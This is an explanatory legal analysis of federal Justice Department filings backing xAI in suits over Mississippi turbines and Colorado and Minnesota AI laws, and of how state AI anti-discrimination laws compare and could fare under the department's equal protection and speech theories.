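The department drew its reasons from a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley called Grok one of only four advanced proprietary models that can support national security work, and one of three suited to the most sensitive work on classified networks. He said it helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran. Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, added a letter warning that the suit could stop the largest private investment in the state's history.

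This justification is more specific than a general wish to help AI companies. But the NAACP had asked the court to stop the turbines only until xAI obtained permits, so the military's loss would depend on how long permitting took and what other power xAI could find. The motion also cites a presidential memorandum criticizing earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The memorandum could support a defense of Grok, since the Pentagon has few alternatives, but it could also lead a reader to ask why losing one supplier would hurt so much.

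The department also argued that the judge had no authority to weigh any of this. Courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and the department wanted the same rule to cover its decision to end enforcement by someone else. On that theory, the judge would have to dismiss the case whether the reason was a war or a favor to a donor. Daly and Condon's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, who called the argument "particularly audacious" and said the department was claiming it could dismiss a lawsuit "on any ground and all grounds".

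The United States had apparently never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that a court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. Taking that step for the president's largest donor looks like special treatment, but the argument could also reach citizen suits under other statutes, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. An administration trying to loosen environmental rules for business in general would want the power to have such suits dismissed, whoever owned the turbines. Reinoehl's *Trump's DOJ Attempts to Erode Another Pillar of Citizens' Involvement*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, also objects to the loss of citizens' role in enforcement.

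### The rulings in Mississippi

Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the motion by September 18, so the government treated her silence as a refusal and appealed. xAI supported a pause in the case and told the appeals court on October 12 that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, denied the pause because Judge Brown had not yet ruled.

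On October 19 she let the United States join the case but refused to dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen suit by itself. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act "for whatever reason". The department's motive was therefore irrelevant to the outcome, and she did not find that the department was protecting Musk as a donor.

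Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". The headline of Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) is accurate but makes the filing sound like more of an escalation than it was. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains that Judge Brown had told the government to file a formal pleading by October 23 if it wanted to take part. In that pleading, the department mostly repeated the argument she had just rejected, perhaps to preserve it for appeal.

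On October 30 she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the plant was not a "mobile source" exempt from permits and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind her. She also rejected xAI's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the people who bring them sue "on their own behalf" and do not exercise the government's executive power. That reasoning defeats most of the department's constitutional theory, at least in her court.

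The case is not over, and the court has not imposed any penalty. On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues, and Judge Brown set a hearing for August 24. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request.

In Mississippi, the department emphasized that the state had decided no permit was necessary and that the NAACP should not upset that decision, but in Colorado it asked a court to overturn a state's decision. The cases differ legally because Mississippi was administering a federal program, while Colorado had written its own law. Still, either a policy of clearing obstacles for AI companies or a policy of helping xAI would explain both filings, and respect for states would not.

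### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

Minnesota's law bars companies from letting users turn a real person's picture into a realistic nude. It took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment and that it is too strict, because a company can be liable even if it did not know or intend that a user would get around its safeguards. xAI says it already forbids such images and has sued users who made them.

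On August 18, the day before a hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest. This was a much smaller step than it took in the other two cases. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department did not join the lawsuit or take a side on the injunction. The department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* also reports that the department warned of a patchwork of state rules, the same complaint that opens the December 2025 order.

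A brief like this still helps a company, because the federal government is telling the judge that it sees a national interest in the case, a claim xAI could not credibly make for itself.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on September 4 because of xAI's delay and the lack of irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply", according to AI Challenge Watch. He did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional.

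xAI did better on appeal. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted xAI an injunction and put the law on hold for now, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report. That is the most valuable court order xAI has won over a state's objection in these cases. It is temporary, and nothing reported about it shows that the department's brief made a difference.

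Minnesota's ban would be a surprising choice for the department to oppose on policy grounds alone. The December 2025 order told the president's advisers to leave lawful state child safety rules alone when drafting federal legislation, and Minnesota defends its ban partly as protection for children. The legislature passed the ban overwhelmingly, and Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison called it a "bipartisan law" in his office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026).

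But the order's exception covers only proposed legislation, and the Minnesota law also protects adults. Other companies that make image generators might also worry about liability without fault. The filing is therefore consistent with the administration's stated policy, but the policy did not require it.

### Where the department stayed out

The federal government has not automatically helped xAI. No Justice Department filing has come to light in xAI's suit over California's training-data law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* described the state's brief in July, when the case was on appeal. The case fits the December 2025 order, which specifically objects to state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, as xAI says California's law does. A government determined to help Musk at every opportunity would probably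 have filed in this case.

The Justice Department's absence is only modest evidence, since it may have stayed away for tactical reasons. A trial judge had already found that xAI's arguments would probably fail.

The administration faces a harder question about whether it has gone to court against state AI laws when Musk had no stake. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that the AI Litigation Task Force exists only to bring such challenges. Yet the administration's only known court filings against state AI laws are in two cases that xAI started, though a full search of court dockets might turn up others.

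The "no stake" test is hard to meet because xAI sells a general-purpose model and so has some interest in almost every state AI law. A fairer comparison would be a similar lawsuit by another company. The favoritism charge would be much weaker if the department had joined such a suit and much stronger if it had declined to, but no example of either has come to light. xAI's readiness to sue may also matter. It challenged laws in three states between December 2025 and July 2026, so a department that waits for companies to sue will often find xAI among the plaintiffs.

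Outside the courts, the administration's campaign is clearly wider than Musk's interests. The FTC's proposed policy statement would apply to every AI developer. It also targeted Colorado after the state repealed its 2024 law, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. By then, xAI had little left to gain from attacking that law.

### Musk's money and access

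Daly and Condon report that Musk led the administration's cost-cutting initiative, the Department of Government Efficiency, in early 2025, and that he is now "pouring money into midterms". He spent more than $250 million to elect Trump in 2024, according to federal campaign records.

His rocket company, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also holds billions of dollars in federal contracts. It went public on June 12, 2026, in the largest stock offering to date, which made Musk the world's first trillionaire. The department filed its motion in the Mississippi case three days later, on the deadline the court had set, so the date alone doesn't prove that the government was favoring him. Still, any ruling that shut down the turbines would have affected a company whose shares had just started trading.

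Musk still has access to the president. A photograph in Akram-Boshar's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* (2026) shows him speaking beside Trump at the White House on September 29, after a meeting about AI. Other AI executives also attended, so he was not the only one with access.

Trump and Musk fell out publicly in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and in early July Musk announced plans for a rival political party. Trump signed the order against "woke AI" on July 23, during that quarrel, so it is hard to see the order as a reward to Musk. The administration has a weaker defense for the April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability, because Musk was still working for the government when Trump signed it.

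Musk's donations give the administration a motive to help xAI, and they give the public a good reason to want an explanation when it does, but they don't show why officials acted. Donors usually support candidates who already agree with them, and Musk had complained about "woke" AI for years. If he backed Trump partly because they agreed on this, the department could be expected to file in Colorado whether or not it was doing him a favor.

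### The administration's best replies

The administration's best defense is that the Colorado filing looks like part of a policy it was already pursuing before xAI sued. Trump told the attorney general to look for constitutional defects in state disparate-impact laws a year before the department joined xAI's case, and he criticized Colorado by name in his December 2025 order. Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, three months before xAI sued. The department then made a broader equal protection claim than xAI had, and in June it applied similar reasoning to federal employment law, where Musk had no special interest.

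The other replies are sound but prove less:

- *Colorado's own leaders had criticized the law.* Polis signed it with reservations and Weiser called it problematic. Neither had accepted the department's theory that it compelled racial discrimination, and both had wanted to repair it. Their criticism shows that opposing the law was respectable, which is some answer to a charge of favoritism.
- *Others disliked it too.* The Miami Herald reported that both the technology industry and groups that want to regulate AI had criticized the rules. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, quoted by Fox News, predicted that developers would restrict lawful speech from their systems to comply. Companies across the industry stood to gain if the law fell.
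- *The department needed somebody else's lawsuit.* The civil rights statute it used allows it to join an existing case, not to start one. xAI appears to have been the only company that sued over the 2024 law, so the department had no other plaintiff to choose.

The last reply explains the choice of partner in Colorado, but it doesn't apply to Mississippi, where xAI was the defendant and the department had no state AI law to oppose. It also doesn't explain the tone of the Colorado announcement, in which Dhillon, the head of the Civil Rights Division, wrote "We join @xai's landmark suit". A government lawyer with an independent constitutional objection might have kept more distance from the company, though political appointees often talk like this about causes they believe in.

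### Benefit, favoritism or a bargain

The evidence clearly supports the charge that the federal government tried to benefit xAI. It backed the company's position in three cases, and in Mississippi it tried to end a lawsuit that could cost xAI a lot of money. It is less clear how much xAI gained. Judge Brown rejected the attempt in Mississippi. In Colorado, xAI and Weiser jointly asked for the stay on the day the department joined, and the resulting order also protects every other company.

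Favoritism is a stronger charge, because it means that a company without Musk's connections would not have received the same help. That seems unlikely in Colorado, where the administration had wanted to attack the law for months and would probably have joined a suit by almost any AI developer. The Minnesota brief is more suspicious, because Minnesota's law fit the administration's stated priorities poorly, but the department asked for very little in it.

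The charge of favoritism is strongest in Mississippi, where it is plausible but unproved. The Justice Department made an unprecedented argument for a company owned by Trump's biggest donor and claimed that no court could examine its reasons. The Pentagon's use of Grok is a serious alternative explanation, and it would apply to only a few other companies.

A bargain would mean that Musk gave money or support in return for the filings. The Supreme Court held in *McCormick v. United States* (1991) that to convict an official of extortion for taking a campaign contribution, prosecutors must show that the official explicitly promised official action in return. The public evidence does not come close to meeting that standard. No known message, meeting or witness connects Musk's spending to any of the three filings, and the policy behind the Colorado filing developed partly while he and Trump were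 enemies.

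## What the case means for other states' AI anti-discrimination laws

The Justice Department's argument against Colorado would work equally well for another plaintiff in another state. If a state violates the Equal Protection Clause by pressing companies to even out results between racial groups, then Illinois, California and New Jersey do too. But Colorado repealed its 2024 law before any judge ruled, so the case set no precedent. So far it is useful mainly as a list of objections: that the law compelled discrimination (count one), that its diversity exemption authorized discrimination (count two), and that it restricted and compelled speech (xAI's claim).

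| Law | Liability for disparate impact | Exempts diversity efforts | Testing or disclosure | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI employment law | Yes, with no express defense | No | Notice to employees | State human rights agency; private suits | In force since January 1, 2026; notice rules postponed |
| Illinois Civil Rights Safeguard Act | Yes, with a business-necessity defense in employment | No | Neither | State human rights agency; private suits | Signed July 31, 2026; starts in 2027 |
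| Texas AI law | No; requires intent | No | Notice from government agencies and health care providers | Attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California civil rights rules | Yes, with the usual defenses | No | No duty to test, but testing counts as evidence | Civil Rights Department; private suits | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| California privacy rules | No | No | Notice, access, opt-out and privacy risk assessments | Privacy agency; attorney general | In force; duties on automated decisions start January 1, 2027 |
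| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Yes, with a defense | None known | No general duty known | Division on Civil Rights; private suits | In force since December 15, 2025 |
| New York City bias-audit law | No | No | Yearly independent audit, published results and notice | City consumer and worker protection department | Enforced since July 2023 |

Count two doesn't obviously apply to any law on this list, because no other state is known to have copied Colorado's diversity exemption. Connecticut's 2026 law appears to require notices about automated hiring tools and to leave liability to the state's existing employment law. If so, it resembles Colorado's 2026 law and would be hard to challenge on equal protection grounds.

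### Illinois: liability for effects

Illinois has the law most exposed to count one. Under *Public Act 103-0804*, an employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on a protected basis. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and applies even to many businesses with a single employee. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, and must tell employees when they use AI for these decisions.

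Suppose the furniture chain opens a store in Peoria, Illinois, and its program again sends 60 of every 100 men to an interview but only 40 of every 100 women. Under the 2024 Colorado law, the chain could have defended itself by showing that it took reasonable care. The Illinois AI law has no such defense, and it does not expressly let an employer show that a practice is necessary to the business. *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a guide from the human resources association SHRM, calls the provision a "blanket ban". A rejected applicant in Illinois could also bring a claim herself, which the Colorado law did not allow.

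The Illinois law therefore creates stronger pressure to equalize results than Colorado's did. Read literally, it bases liability on results alone, and the Supreme Court raised constitutional doubts about that kind of liability in *Inclusive Communities*.

Illinois has two decent replies. Its AI law does not require employers to track results by race or sex, so the second step of the department's argument depends on employers' caution rather than a legal duty. A court could also avoid the constitutional problem by reading "discrimination" to include the defenses available in other disparate-impact cases.

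The ban is also loosely drafted because it protects "employees", which the statute defines to include applicants for apprenticeships without mentioning other job applicants. A court would probably protect the woman in Peoria anyway, because a ban on biased recruitment and hiring would otherwise accomplish little.

Illinois has since enacted a broader law, the *Civil Rights Safeguard Act*, that fixes much of this. It covers all hiring criteria, whether a person or a program applies them, and protects "individuals". An employer can defend a practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", a phrase borrowed from Title VII. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a less discriminatory effect.

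The act creates similar liability for lenders, credit card companies and public accommodations such as shops. For these businesses, the practice must be necessary to a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest", and the act does not specify which side must prove that it is.

In June the Office of Legal Counsel set three limits on disparate-impact liability under Title VII and wrote that each one is essential. If the same limits applied to states, the Illinois act would have trouble with all three:

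- *Justification.* Illinois uses Title VII's words, but its own courts decide what "business necessity" means in a state statute and could require much more than the sensible reason that would satisfy the opinion.
- *Cause.* Illinois lets people challenge "groups of practices or policies", not just one particular practice. This may matter less for AI, since a program that ranks applicants is arguably one practice however many inputs it has.
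- *Alternatives.* Illinois requires only an alternative that could serve the business need, not an equally effective one. In the invented example of three hiring models, the slightly less accurate model 3 might qualify in Illinois, but it would fail the opinion's test.

Illinois does not have to follow the opinion, and its wording on alternatives is closer than the opinion's to what the Supreme Court wrote in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015. A judge who applied that decision as it stands would probably uphold most of the act.

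The act also protects people with arrest or conviction records. Christlieb, Topic and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay*, an alert from the employment law firm Littler, warn that background checks will often disproportionately screen out these people, so employers may have to justify the checks. The Office of Legal Counsel treats background checks as presumptively job-related. But the equal protection objection is weak here, because the Constitution gives people with criminal records no special protection as a group, and an employer that relaxes its background check for everyone is not sorting applicants by race.

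xAI's speech claim would be hard to transfer to Illinois, because both laws regulate what employers do with applicants. A developer might feel pressure from customers to change its model, but it has no duty of its own comparable to the one in Colorado. That could change if Illinois treats vendors as employers' agents. The state's proposed notice rules would have done so for some technology companies, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), a law firm's client update. The rules would have required employers to name the AI product and its developer, describe the system's purpose and the data it collects, and give a contact for questions. These are mostly plain facts, so an objection to compelled speech would be weak.

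The Safeguard Act sets no start date, and sources disagree on when it takes effect. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), another law firm summary, gives January 1, 2027, while the legislature's page gives June 1, 2027. Illinois's constitution generally delays a bill passed after May 31 until the following June, so the June date is probably right if the legislature passed the bill after May 31.

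### Texas: liability for intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. Unequal results can still be evidence, but the attorney general also needs other evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer women.

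Count one fails at its first step against the Texas law, because the law makes nobody liable for an unintended disparity. Count two also fails, because the law has no diversity exemption. It protects every race, so a company that built a program to reject white applicants in the name of diversity could violate it. Texas also avoided a problem with Colorado's definition by requiring that the discrimination violate "state or federal law", so a court can look to those laws for the meaning of "unlawful".

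xAI would have little to say about speech either. It could train Grok however it liked, provided that it did not intend unlawful discrimination. The attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, performance measures and known limitations after receiving a complaint, but this is closer to an ordinary investigation than to forced publication. Like the 2024 Colorado law, the Texas act also provides that it imposes no requirement that adversely affects free speech.

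The legal safety leaves applicants with less protection. Suppose the furniture chain uses the same program in Houston, notices the gap between men and women, and keeps the program because replacing it would be expensive. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Feeney*, the chain has acted in spite of the harm to women, not because of it, so it probably lacks the intent that Texas requires.

Even with proof of intent, the attorney general would have to give the chain 60 days to fix the problem. If the chain failed to fix it, the penalty would be $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considered curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one the court considered incurable, plus daily penalties for a continuing violation. The applicant could not sue under the act.

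She might not even be able to complain through the official channel. The act tells the attorney general to set up a website where a "consumer" can report violations, but its definition of that word excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". The attorney general can use the act's power to demand documents only after a complaint through that website. On a literal reading, the attorney general's investigative powers are therefore weakest in hiring, where AI discrimination has attracted the most attention. Insurers already subject to discrimination rules are exempt from the ban, and federally insured banks count as complying if they follow banking law.

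Texas had considered a bill much closer to Colorado's law. A December 2024 draft would have required developers, distributors and deployers to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess high-risk systems, according to the summary *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The enacted version still includes a presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care. The wording looks like a leftover from the draft. Governor Greg Abbott signed the narrower act in June 2025, almost ten months before xAI sued Colorado, so the lawsuit cannot explain the change.

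The chain is also subject to Chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, which has allowed disparate-impact claims in employment since the 1990s, in terms close to Title VII's. The applicant in Houston could sue under either Chapter 21 or Title VII without proving intent. If a court accepted count one in its broadest form, Texas's AI law would survive, but Chapter 21 would be at risk.

### California and New Jersey: older law applied to AI

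California's Civil Rights Council and New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights wrote rules explaining how their states' existing discrimination laws apply to AI, without creating a new offense.

California's rules bar employers from using automated decision systems that discriminate against applicants or employees, including through disparate impact, subject to the usual defenses. The rules do not require bias testing, but whether an employer tested its system is relevant in a lawsuit, as are the quality and recency of the testing and the employer's response to the results. Employers must keep records from these systems for four years.

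California's approach is a milder version of what the department objected to in Colorado. A California employer has a good reason to compare results by race and sex, but it doesn't break any rule if it chooses not to. The department could still argue that this puts pressure on employers, but the same argument would apply to any paper exam.

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) are broader, covering housing, lending, employment, public accommodations and contracting. The division proposed them in June 2024, before Trump returned to office, and adopted them in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), a law firm summary, explains that the rules mostly restate a three-step test from New Jersey's Supreme Court, similar to the one under Title VII.

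New Jersey's disparate impact rules use automated application tools and facial analysis software as examples of hiring technology that can have a disparate impact, according to the state's announcement in Insider NJ (2025). In March 2026 the state's Division on Civil Rights added answers to common questions. Under those answers, employers are responsible for automated tools they get from vendors, whoever developed them, according to *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026).

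New Jersey's attorney general called these rules the "most comprehensive state-level disparate impact regulations in the country". According to the same announcement, they "do not create additional liability" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). The second statement matters more for a constitutional challenge. If a court struck down only the rules, the state's discrimination statute and the decisions interpreting it would still impose the same liability, so a challenger would have to attack those too.

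Count one therefore applies in principle to California's and New Jersey's rules, but it applies to Title VII in much the same way. A judge could have struck down Colorado's law as an isolated experiment that had never taken effect, but striking down New Jersey's doctrine would mean rejecting an approach that American courts have used since *Griggs*. The speech claim is also weak in both states because the rules regulate employers' decisions, not what a developer's model may output.

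### Laws that rely on disclosure

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

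New York City sets no passing score, so the furniture chain could publish a ratio of 0.67 for women and keep using its program. The city's law therefore doesn't impose the disparate-impact liability that count one attacks. The department could argue that publication shames employers into balancing their numbers, much as the FCC's comparisons pressured radio stations in the *Lutheran Church* case. But the FCC controlled the stations' licenses, while the city fines employers for skipping the audit or the notice, regardless of the audit's results.

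The ratios could also help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, which gives employers a reason to avoid the audit. Avoiding it is easy because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had posted an audit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the rest broke the law or had no covered tool.

Employers have a better argument under the First Amendment. They could argue that a selection ratio is misleading because it ignores applicants' qualifications, and that the city is forcing them to publish evidence against themselves. But anyone with the data can check the ratio, so it looks like the kind of factual disclosure that *Zauderer* permits. A judge might well uphold the requirement if employers can add an explanation. xAI would not be the natural plaintiff, since the duty to publish falls on employers.

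California's privacy agency also relies mostly on disclosure. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before they use technology to replace human judgment in important decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care. People can ask how a business used the technology in their case, and can often opt out. These duties do not apply if a recruiter understands the program's output, reviews it with other information and has the authority to change the result.

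An exception for hiring tools includes a small antidiscrimination rule. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers that want the exception therefore have a reason to test their systems. Because they can honor the opt-out instead, the rule would be difficult to describe as compelled discrimination.

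The risk assessments that the privacy agency requires are more vulnerable, because a business has to weigh the benefits of some data practices against the risks to the public, which involves judgment as well as facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept California from enforcing a rule that made online businesses report on how their products might harm children, because the rule required them to express opinions on a contested subject. The agency's lawyers can argue that its assessments concern the handling of personal data. xAI's appeal over training-data summaries could also matter, since a Ninth Circuit ruling binds federal courts in California.

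The two theories threaten these laws in nearly opposite order. Count one most threatens the Illinois AI law, followed by the Illinois Safeguard Act and the California and New Jersey civil rights rules. It could challenge little in New York City's law and almost nothing in Texas's. The speech claim is strongest against California's risk assessments and New York City's published audits. Texas's law is the safest from both claims.

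### What states have done since April 2026

No governor or legislature outside Colorado is known to have cited xAI's lawsuit, or the Justice Department's part in it, as the reason for changing an AI discrimination law. But states have responded openly to the wider federal retreat from disparate impact, most clearly in Illinois.

Illinois officials announced the Safeguard Act on February 5, two months before xAI sued. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *IDHR, State Senator Adriane Johnson Announce Legislation to Strengthen Anti-Discrimination Protections* (2026) gives the reason in its subtitle, "as federal protections erode". When the bill passed, the agency again referred to federal policy changes in *Illinois General Assembly Approves Legislation to Preserve Civil Rights Protections for Illinoisians* (2026). The announcements show a state expanding disparate-impact liability while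 Colorado was dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination from its AI law, though neither is evidence that Illinois was responding to Colorado.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg groups Illinois with California, New York and New Jersey, which had already written disparate impact into state law. It attributes the recent activity in New York, New Jersey and Illinois to Trump's April 2025 order. That account fits Illinois's own explanation better than New Jersey's timing, because New Jersey proposed its rules ten months before the order.

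Illinois has also delayed its rules on AI notices. Its human rights agency announced proposed rules on May 15, the day after Polis signed Colorado's replacement law, but on June 2 it postponed them and canceled a public hearing. According to Seyfarth, the agency said it needed to keep working with other state agencies. Nothing public links the postponement to the Colorado stay five weeks earlier. The Illinois statute still requires employers to give notice, but there are no rules on when or how.

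States had begun to retreat from Colorado's original model before the court case. Texas dropped its similar duties in 2025, and in March of that year Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI similar to Colorado's. Legislators in other states already had reasons to avoid the model, including its cost to small companies and Colorado's trouble putting it into effect.

State attorneys general have resisted the administration directly, though mostly in comments on federal proposals. Twenty-one of them opposed the FTC's policy statement in July. In August, a group of 22 objected to the EEOC's plan to stop collecting data on the race and sex of large employers' workers, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026). State civil rights agencies use the data to investigate complaints,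 so losing it would make a disparity harder to find even in states that still forbid it. Colorado joined both groups. Neither was responding to xAI's case, and the August objection did not concern AI specifically.

Abbott was more accommodating when he signed the Texas act. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) includes his statement that, if federal law ultimately bars states from enforcing AI rules, state agencies should ensure that "federal funding will not be compromised". He wrote this in June 2025, before the December order threatened states' broadband money. His statement suggests that a credible enough threat to funding could affect even a state whose law the department has no apparent reason to attack.

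No other federal suit against a state AI discrimination law is publicly known. This may be partly because the department's approach in Colorado requires a company willing to sue first. An Illinois employer that sued would have to tell a court, and its own applicants, that it expected its AI to produce unequal results.

### What would remain if these laws fell

Much depends on why a court strikes down a law. If a court struck down the Illinois AI law because it lacks a business-necessity defense, the woman in Peoria could still bring a claim under Title VII, or under the Safeguard Act once it takes effect. If a court instead held that governments may never impose liability for disparate impact by race or sex, those claims would be in danger too. Bans on intentional discrimination would survive either ruling, and under the department's reasoning, disparate-impact rules on age would too.

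Federal agencies are already doing less to enforce disparate-impact rules. The EEOC has declined to investigate charges based on disparate impact and has dropped lawsuits or parts of them, according to Christlieb and colleagues. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its rules for recipients of federal money. Most enforcement now falls to private plaintiffs, who have to find a lawyer and prove a pattern that only the employer or vendor can see.

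*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important test of whether they can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and got none. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which supplied the software, rather than the employers that rejected him.

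Workday argued that it was not the plaintiff's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed because federal employment law also covers an employer's agents. She reasoned that Workday could be an agent if employers had given it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. An AI developer can therefore face liability under ordinary civil rights law, even without a statute like Colorado's. The theory applies more readily to a company whose product screens people out than to one that only supplies a general model, such as xAI.

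Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination at the same stage because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The case went forward on disparate impact. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. That group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period. The claims involving Black and female applicants survived in June 2026. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

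Count one hardly affects age claims like Mobley's, but two federal appeals courts have held that the disparate-impact part of the federal age discrimination law protects employees and not outside applicants. One of those courts covers Illinois, so an older applicant there cannot bring the federal disparate-impact claim that Mobley is bringing in California. The Safeguard Act would fill that gap because it protects "individuals" aged 40 and over.

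Housing and credit have their own statutes. Tenants with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to limit its scoring of applicants with vouchers. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate-impact claims. Such claims are less secure in credit, because the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits them and the federal consumer bureau has removed them from its regulation.

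State attorneys general can also use general laws against AI discrimination. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from the student lender Earnest over an underwriting model that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state had no AI discrimination statute and relied on consumer protection and fair lending law. Earnest did not admit liability.

### The choices open to a legislature

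A legislature that wants to avoid a case like Colorado's could copy Texas and require proof of intent to discriminate. This would defeat count one and most of xAI's speech claim, but the law would no longer cover unintentional discrimination, the harm that software most often causes. Mobley's intent claims failed, and similar claims under such a law would likely fail too. A model's written explanations may not help an investigator either, as Karvonen and Marks' test of Claude showed.

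Notice and appeal rights, like those in the 2026 Colorado law, protect people against errors in the information about them. The bookkeeper in Pueblo could correct an error in her file, but she could not learn from the file that the program favors men. A right to appeal also mainly helps people with the time and confidence to use it, and a reviewer who trusts the program may repeat its decision.

A state that relies on existing discrimination law keeps liability for unequal results, and courts already understand the defenses. New Jersey's approach is a sensible version of this because it makes clear that buying software from a vendor does not excuse an employer. But the state gives up prevention, since nobody has to look for a problem before the software rejects thousands of people. The rejected applicants then have to prove a disparity using data they do not hold. Published audits like New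 York City's could supply some of that evidence if the city checked which employers need one.

A state could also keep Colorado's duty of reasonable care and fix the weakest parts of the law. It could define "unlawful" by reference to existing civil rights law, as Texas did, and add an express business-necessity defense. It could leave out the diversity exemption, since ordinary outreach is generally legal without one, and tell companies to correct disparities by race-neutral means. These changes would eliminate count two and make count one much harder to win. The state would still risk a lawsuit, because the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to many race-neutral corrections. But unlike under the other models, companies would still have a legal duty to look for disparities before applicants have to prove them.
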